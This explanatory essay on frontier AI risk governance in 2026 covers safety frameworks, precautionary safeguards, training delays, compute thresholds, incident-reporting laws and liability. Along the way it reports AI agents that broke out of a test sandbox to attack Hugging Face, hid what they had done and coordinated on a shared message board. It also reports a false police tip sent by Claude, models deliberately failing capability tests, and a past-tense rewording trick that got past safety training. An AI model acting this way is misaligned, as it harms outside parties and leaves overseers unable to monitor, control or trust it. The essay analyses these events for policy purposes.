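Someone has to list a danger before anyone tests for it. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list in its Preparedness Framework, arguing that it did not meet the company's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that argument unconvincing. Later that month OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, and sycophancy fell under none of the three remaining areas. This gap is partly deliberate, since the framework covers only the gravest harms, but it leaves the rest to ordinary release tests.

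Listing the right danger isn't always enough to prevent it. OpenAI was already tracking cybersecurity when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and the attack came out of a test meant to measure that capability. The frameworks treat testing as a safe step before the risky one, which is no longer a good assumption for agents.

Models also improve between assessments. Anthropic published risk reports six months apart, in February and August 2026. At the pace METR measured that year, the length of the tasks models can finish roughly triples in that time.

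The safety margin has to cover abilities that testers failed to bring out, and nobody knows how large those are. Anthropic's original sixfold margin assumed that danger grows fairly steadily with compute. An emergent ability could use up that margin without warning, and so could better tools or prompts.

Even with good evidence, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data from Anthropic. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating research.

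### What changed in 2026

Anthropic made the largest change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original policy was to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic replaced that policy with a substantially different version in February 2026, and by July the new policy had reached version 3.4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) centres on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports. It also contains recommendations for the industry and an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors.

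The policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that the new version abandons Anthropic's promise to slow down or stop on its own when it can't show that the risk is acceptable. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Both descriptions seem fair. A fixed promise to stop is hard to keep if the tests can't show whether a model has crossed the line, but outsiders can check a fixed promise more easily than a judgement.

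Google DeepMind's April update added "tracked capability levels" in some areas and merged its rules on misalignment with those on automated AI research. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the update as an improvement but notes that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with little outside accountability. OpenAI kept its 2025 framework as the foundation and in May published a second document explaining how its practices fit new legal requirements.

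### Adding safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. Its policy required them for a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had ruled this out for every earlier model, but could not rule it out for Opus 4. Establishing whether Opus 4 had the ability would have taken more study, so Anthropic switched on the safeguards without waiting for a firm answer. They included filters that block dangerous conversations about such weapons, and limits on how fast data can leave the computers that store the model's weights.

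When a test is inconclusive, a developer taking this kind of precaution adds safeguards and keeps them until it has evidence that the model is not dangerous, rather than waiting for evidence that it is. That makes sense when the safeguard is ready and does little harm compared with the harm it might prevent. For example, a biology filter inconveniences some biologists even if it proves unnecessary, but it might stop somebody from using the model to start an epidemic.

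OpenAI made a similar decision about Astra in August 2026, before the model's release. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before, based on tests run over the previous few days and the opinions of experts.

Precaution also has weaknesses. Once testers can't rule out a danger in one model, they probably can't rule it out in a stronger one, so the test stops helping the developer decide. Safeguards can also fail. A commentary on Anthropic's August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed for eleven months, and then revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. For some dangers, such as a model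 that hides its aims, nobody has a reliable safeguard.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also limit who uses a model until it understands the model better. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) says that by March 2026 Anthropic had "stumbled upon" hacking ability in its Mythos model comparable to a national government's. In April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations, but not the public, use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. Amodei says delaying Mythos was one of the choices that cost Anthropic money.

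Staged release gives defenders a head start and can reveal problems while there are few users. It works best against deliberate misuse by outsiders. It is less effective against a model's own unwanted actions, because the developer's staff are usually the first to give a new model difficult work and access to valuable systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misalignment is more likely to lead to catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use. For example, the research model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face had never been released.

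### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The reasons, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), were to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment before starting the run. Unlike OpenAI's training pauses earlier in the year, the delay did not follow an incident. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on advancing its models to safety projects.

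Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving AI capabilities.

The AI Futures Project estimated how much time these steps would gain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is so small because research continues during the six weeks. Much of what the researchers learn in that time presumably goes into the January run, which starts later but with a better training recipe.

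The 14-day wait does more because it applies to every new frontier model.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that fully automates AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | AI that fully automates AI research | about 2 months |
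| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

Anthropic has adopted only the 14-day wait, and Amodei has proposed the longer one as a legal requirement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During each wait, researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

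In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day delay hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where slowing down a little doesn't help a driver who can't see the edge. The comparison fits if the remaining safety problems need years of work, as Lifland believes, but a short delay could matter a great deal if some of them need only weeks.

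These estimates are forecasts, with wide ranges around each median. They depend on the assumption that AI will soon do much of the work of AI research, and the AI Futures Project forecast too large a contribution from AI for 2025. If new models contribute less than the group expects, keeping them out of research for two weeks will delay progress less.

The estimates also measure only time. Spending six weeks making weights harder to steal could be worthwhile even if it did not delay the next model's dangerous abilities. To judge that, an outsider would need to know what standard Anthropic set for the January run and whether the company met it.

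### Arguing that a model is too weak to do harm

A developer that goes ahead needs some reason to think the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's August 2026 report rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) had rated it as very low for the summer 2025 models.

On October 20, 2026, METR published its assessment of the newer rating, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that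 its methods would reveal a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

METR had used similar reasoning before. Its 2025 review of the pilot report agreed that the risk of sabotage was low, partly because of Opus 4's limited capabilities. In May 2026 it agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but thought Anthropic's report had not established this. METR based its conclusion on later evidence, including its own tests, that the model could not do such research.

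An invented example shows why this kind of argument weakens as models improve. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things: the model has harmful aims (a chance of 1 in 10), it can carry them out unnoticed (1 in 100), and the safeguards fail (1 in 2). Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 2,000. Now suppose a later model can certainly act unnoticed. If nothing else changes, the risk rises to 1 in 20, because it was low mainly due to the earlier model's limited ability to act unnoticed. The true increase would probably be larger, since a model better at acting unnoticed is also more likely to get past the safeguards.

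Evidence that a model lacks a capability is also getting harder to collect. By August 2026, models already scored close to the maximum on Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research. A capable model might also fail a test on purpose. Anthropic's report lists among its limitations that models may be better at acting covertly than the company believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they are scaled up.

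To keep the overall risk in the example at 1 in 2,000, the developer would have to make harmful aims or failed safeguards a hundred times less likely. Researchers don't yet know how to demonstrate an improvement of that size. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to do well on those tests.

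### Who gains and who pays

Investors can use scaling laws and benchmark trends to predict fairly well how much a larger training run will improve average performance. Nobody can predict the harm as accurately, and some of it will fall on people who have no say in the decision, as it did at Hugging Face.

Suppose a company expects a profit of $500 million from a training run. The run could also cause an accident that would cost $100 billion, of which the company would pay only $5 billion before going bankrupt. Experts put the chance of this between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100.

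| Chance of an accident | Company's expected gain | Expected gain counting harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $499.5 million | $490 million |
| 1 in 100 | $450 million | −$500 million |

The company should go ahead at either end of the range if it considers only its own interests, so it has little reason to pay for a better estimate. But whether the run is worthwhile for everyone else depends on that estimate. The example leaves out the benefits to the model's users, which also fall largely outside the company and could make the run worthwhile even where the example suggests it is not. Amodei makes this point about medicine.

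Competition makes it harder to slow down. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay is "very substantial", in Amodei's words. Anthropic gave up a noticeable part of any lead it had, while the world gained two or three days by Lifland's estimate. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole field.

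Amodei agrees that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that they can also lead companies to compete on safety. Anthropic asks people who accept its job offers to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in that practice. This gives developers a selfish reason to adopt practices that recruits and customers can see, but much less reason to spend money on risks that outsiders can't see, or to give up a lead. Amodei also acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the race.

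## How regulators act on uncertain forecasts

On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI explained part of the reason in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

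The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but outsiders can't check this because the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the statement appeared.

The US government had time to prepare because two companies had looked for such weaknesses and shared what they found. The EU was in a worse position in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

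Developers produce and hold most of the evidence that regulators need, including records of what a model was trained on. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering training data can keep a model from learning about biological threats. A regulator who doesn't know what the data contained can't tell whether the developer filtered it.

### Acting before the evidence is in

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the choice that governments face an "evidence dilemma". If they act before the evidence of a risk is strong, they may adopt rules that don't work and are hard to remove. If they wait, people may suffer harm that earlier rules would have prevented. Models improve from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. At the pace METR measured in 2026, the length of the software tasks that models can finish would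 grow about a hundredfold in two years.

Testing models before release doesn't remove the dilemma, because test results often fail to predict behaviour in real use, a problem the same report calls the evaluation gap. In one medical study, models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Other researchers got past models' safety training just by rewording harmful requests in the past tense. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, finds growing agreement that the gap exists, even among governments that regulate AI very differently.

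David Collingridge described an older version of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. City planners in 1900 could have designed streets to limit car traffic, but had little reason to. By 1960 planners knew about smog and congestion, but the suburbs already depended on cars.

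Collingridge's dilemma adds a further risk to the evidence dilemma, which is that a government that waits for knowledge may also lose the power to act on it. Some decisions about AI quickly become hard to reverse. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies. If hospitals, banks and schools all rely on the same few models, withdrawing one of them disrupts many services at once.

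Collingridge proposed relying less on forecasts and favouring decisions that are easy to correct if they prove wrong. For AI, this would be a reason to offer a new model through the developer's own servers for a time before publishing its weights.

### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers need some way to decide which models to regulate before anyone has tested them. The EU's AI Act and the state laws in California and New York all use the amount of compute that went into training. A standard estimate is:

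training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from counting the arithmetic. To process one token, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much work, or 4 more. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text, the estimate is:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25

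The EU presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", so this model would face the AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models. It would fall well below the threshold of 10^26 operations in California and New York. The developer would need to train a model of the same size on about 83 trillion tokens to reach that threshold.

The main advantage of this rule is that developers can work out in advance which duties will apply, because they choose a model's size and data before training starts. EU law gives them two weeks to notify the Commission once they know that a model will cross the threshold. Applying the rule doesn't require anyone to predict how the model will behave, but the lawmakers who set the threshold are predicting that most dangerous models will be above it.

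There are several reasons to doubt that prediction:

- **Training methods differ.** Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with about the same compute. As methods improve, a developer can reach a given ability with less compute.
- **Abilities can emerge.** Nobody knows beforehand whether a dangerous one will appear above or below the legal line.
- **Thinking time doesn't count.** Suppose the model above writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer instead of 1,000. It then uses about a hundred times as much compute per answer and may solve much harder problems, but its training compute is still 1.2 × 10^25.
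- **Narrow models can be dangerous.** A small model trained mainly on biological data might help somebody make a weapon while using a tiny fraction of the compute of a general assistant.

Compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide which models to examine more closely, but a poor measure of how dangerous they are. The AI Act allows for this by letting a developer argue that a model above the compute threshold poses no systemic risk, and by letting the Commission apply the same duties to a model below it. To use that power well, the Commission needs evidence about the model's abilities, but the threshold was meant to let it act without such evidence.

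### Duties to assess and forecast risk

When a model crosses the threshold, its developer must look for its risks. The European fines in this table come from *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), and the New York fines come from *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (Chip Dispatch, 2026).

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
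| Training compute | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
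| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

Illinois has a similar law that takes effect in 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws, which all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but it offers companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to identify severe risks, test for them, and decide whether they are acceptable before it releases a model. For each type of risk that it divides into capability levels, it must also forecast when it will have a model beyond the highest level it has reached so far. The forecast can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities,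 and the company has to explain its assumptions.

Regulators can sensibly ask for forecasts, provided they don't expect much precision. Even METR's trend for software left a range of more than a year in 2025, and a realistic range for biology would have to be much wider.

To be useful, a forecast must also reach someone with the authority to act. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code requires companies to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and checking that it is sound. Before the Hugging Face attack, some OpenAI staff knew about the agents' message board, but the leaders who handled a later alert did not. Making a named person responsible for the risk might have helped more than a better prediction.

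The two state laws require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. Each company writes its own framework and so chooses its own thresholds. New York's law also limits which risks a developer has to consider. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to certain kinds of disaster that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* likewise calls for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

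"Foreseeable" presumably means what a careful developer would foresee, not just what a particular developer foresaw, because otherwise a company could reduce its duties by not looking. New York hasn't applied the law to anyone yet, so it isn't clear how strictly the state will read the word.

In practice, the company almost always makes the first judgement. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that there is no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

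The EU's AI Office can now demand documents, test models itself, order changes and have a model withdrawn from the market. However, its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). New York is drawing on its universities instead. SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026) announces a centre where more than 80 researchers will study AI safety and test advanced systems. Governor Kathy Hochul said the stakes were too high to "take AI companies at their word".

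### Reporting what went wrong

Incident reporting seems to avoid the need for prediction, since a company only has to describe what has already happened. Reporting can't prevent the first case of a new kind of harm, but it can help other companies and regulators prevent the next one.

The difficulty lies in deciding what to report. New York's law, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* and other summaries set it out, has four kinds of critical safety incident:

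- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't apply to tests designed to bring out such deception.

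The Hugging Face attack would be hard to classify. No one has reported a death or injury, so only the last category could apply. Some of the agents disguised what they had done during a test of hacking skill, not deception. The category would therefore apply if their conduct showed a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe. That judgement is itself a forecast, and the developer would be the first to make it.

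Many useful warnings fall outside the definition. An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board in late May, before anyone had come to harm. The false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police would not qualify either. The discovery of weaknesses in cryptography probably would not, because no model had escaped control or deceived anyone. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because they are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes.

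A short deadline does little to help if the company doesn't know that anything has happened. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were slow to discover some of their agents' break-ins.

IRMI notes that the reports are also exempt from New York's public records law, and that from 2028 the state will publish a yearly summary without names. Keeping the reports confidential may make companies more candid, and it keeps details of weaknesses away from attackers. But another developer running the same kind of test may not hear about a problem for a year or more unless the state or the company warns it.

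Europe first used its new powers to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24, three weeks after enforcement began. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. Uuk reports that it also asked about signs that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

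### Liability and what a developer could foresee

A government can also leave developers free to act but make them pay for the harm they cause. In many legal systems, someone harmed by another's carelessness can sue for negligence, and the court asks whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the danger and guarded against it.

The American judge Learned Hand expressed the test for negligence as a formula in 1947. Skipping a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a developer could avoid a $1 billion accident by spending $2 million on better monitoring. If the chance of the accident is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $100,000 and the developer can reasonably skip the monitoring. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 million and skipping it is negligent.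 For a new kind of AI accident, experts' estimates could easily differ by that much. After an accident, people also tend to think it was more likely than it seemed beforehand.

Developers may argue that nobody could have foreseen what their model did. OpenAI's description of the Hugging Face attack as a rare coincidence would support that defence. But courts don't always require a defendant to have foreseen the details. In the 1963 British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, workmen left an open manhole with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and it exploded and burned him badly. The explosion was a surprise, but the House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because somebody could have foreseen that a lamp might burn a child.

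A court that reasoned this way about the Hugging Face attack would ask whether OpenAI could have foreseen agents breaking into outside systems. It wouldn't matter that nobody had predicted 1,200 agents sharing a message board. The court would probably find that OpenAI could have, since researchers had warned of that kind of behaviour and the company had built a sandbox to prevent it. A developer could more plausibly argue that the first case of something like emergent misalignment was unforeseeable, but it could not argue this for cases that came after researchers had published the effect.

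Negligence law can discourage developers from looking for risks. A company that records a forecast of harm gives future plaintiffs evidence that it knew of the risk. In principle, courts deal with this by asking what the company ought to have known, but that is harder to prove than knowledge recorded in a memo. Laws that require risk assessments reduce the problem because every developer then has to keep such records.

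Lawmakers can make producers pay for any harm from a defective product, even if the producer was not careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, does this for software, including AI. Foreseeability still matters, because a producer can usually escape liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The directive compensates only individuals, so it would not help a company in Hugging Face's position.

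Even a clear liability rule would leave practical obstacles. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that victims may struggle to trace harm to a particular design choice, and that the model's developer, the firm that built a product on it and the user can all share responsibility. Liability is also a weak deterrent when the damage would bankrupt the developer.

### Precaution, reaction and resilience

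Governments must decide how much to rely on each of these tools, and people who agree about the evidence can still disagree about that decision.

Supporters of precaution want developers to add safeguards before there is strong evidence of danger, mainly because some harms cannot be undone. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, people will already be dying by the time there is evidence that the model was dangerous, and a rule adopted afterwards can prevent only later epidemics. Developers have accepted this reasoning for some risks. Anthropic, for example, added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help with weapons.

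Nobody can rule out every severe harm from a powerful technology, so a strict demand for proof of safety would block useful systems too. Delay also harms people, although those harms are harder to see. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of resistance to self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. Early rules may also target the wrong thing. Lawmakers chose training compute as their measure before developers had learned how much they could gain from letting models reason for longer. Precaution is therefore easiest to defend when the possible harm is extreme and the safeguard imposes little burden and is easy to remove.

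Others would wait for evidence and then react quickly. An incident shows what needs fixing, which a forecast rarely does. Before 2026, few people drafting a rule for AI tests would have thought to require monitoring for message boards shared by supposedly isolated agents, but the requirement was obvious after the Hugging Face attack. Waiting also spares developers from guarding against dangers that never appear.

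But a government can't react until it knows about a problem, and some problems take a long time to repair. Four months after the attack, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for basic facts about their incidents. The companies that found the weaknesses in cryptography had every reason to hurry, yet they don't expect to finish moving their own systems to safer methods until the first half of 2027. If criminals had found the weaknesses first, everyone would have been exposed during those months.

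Kapoor and colleagues argue for a third approach, resilience, which means strengthening society so that it can absorb failures and recover from them. They expect capable models to become widely available, so a policy that depends on nobody obtaining a dangerous model will eventually fail. They favour many kinds of defence, including aligning the models, and call resilience the most neglected. They also think the speed at which AI transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities, which would leave institutions time to adapt.

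Post-quantum cryptography shows the appeal of defences that do not depend on accurate forecasts. Engineers developed it to defend against quantum computers, but it also turned out to protect against the weaknesses that AI models found in older methods, because it relies on different mathematics. They did not need to predict that AI would find those weaknesses, or when.

Slow organisations delay the benefits of AI, as Kapoor and colleagues expect, but the same example shows the main difficulty, which is that they also delay the defences. The new standards already existed, but most organisations had not yet adopted them, and Anthropic and OpenAI had themselves planned to finish the change several years later. Some harms also don't depend on anyone adopting AI. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any institution deciding to let them in.

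Resilience doesn't remove the need for forecasts either. For example, a government with a limited budget has to choose between better software security and larger vaccine stocks, and that choice depends on which threat it expects. Kapoor and colleagues seem to accept this, since they plan regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research, partly to get early warning of AI's effects.

Reaction, precaution and resilience suit different dangers. Reaction was good enough for the flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI began to withdraw within days. Precaution makes more sense for AI help with biological weapons, where one failure could be disastrous and filters already exist. Resilience is most useful in cybersecurity, because somebody will find the flaws in old software whatever any one developer does. People disagree most about loss of control over a very capable AI system. Waiting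 for evidence makes sense to those who expect early failures to be small and visible, but not to those who think the first serious failure could be permanent.
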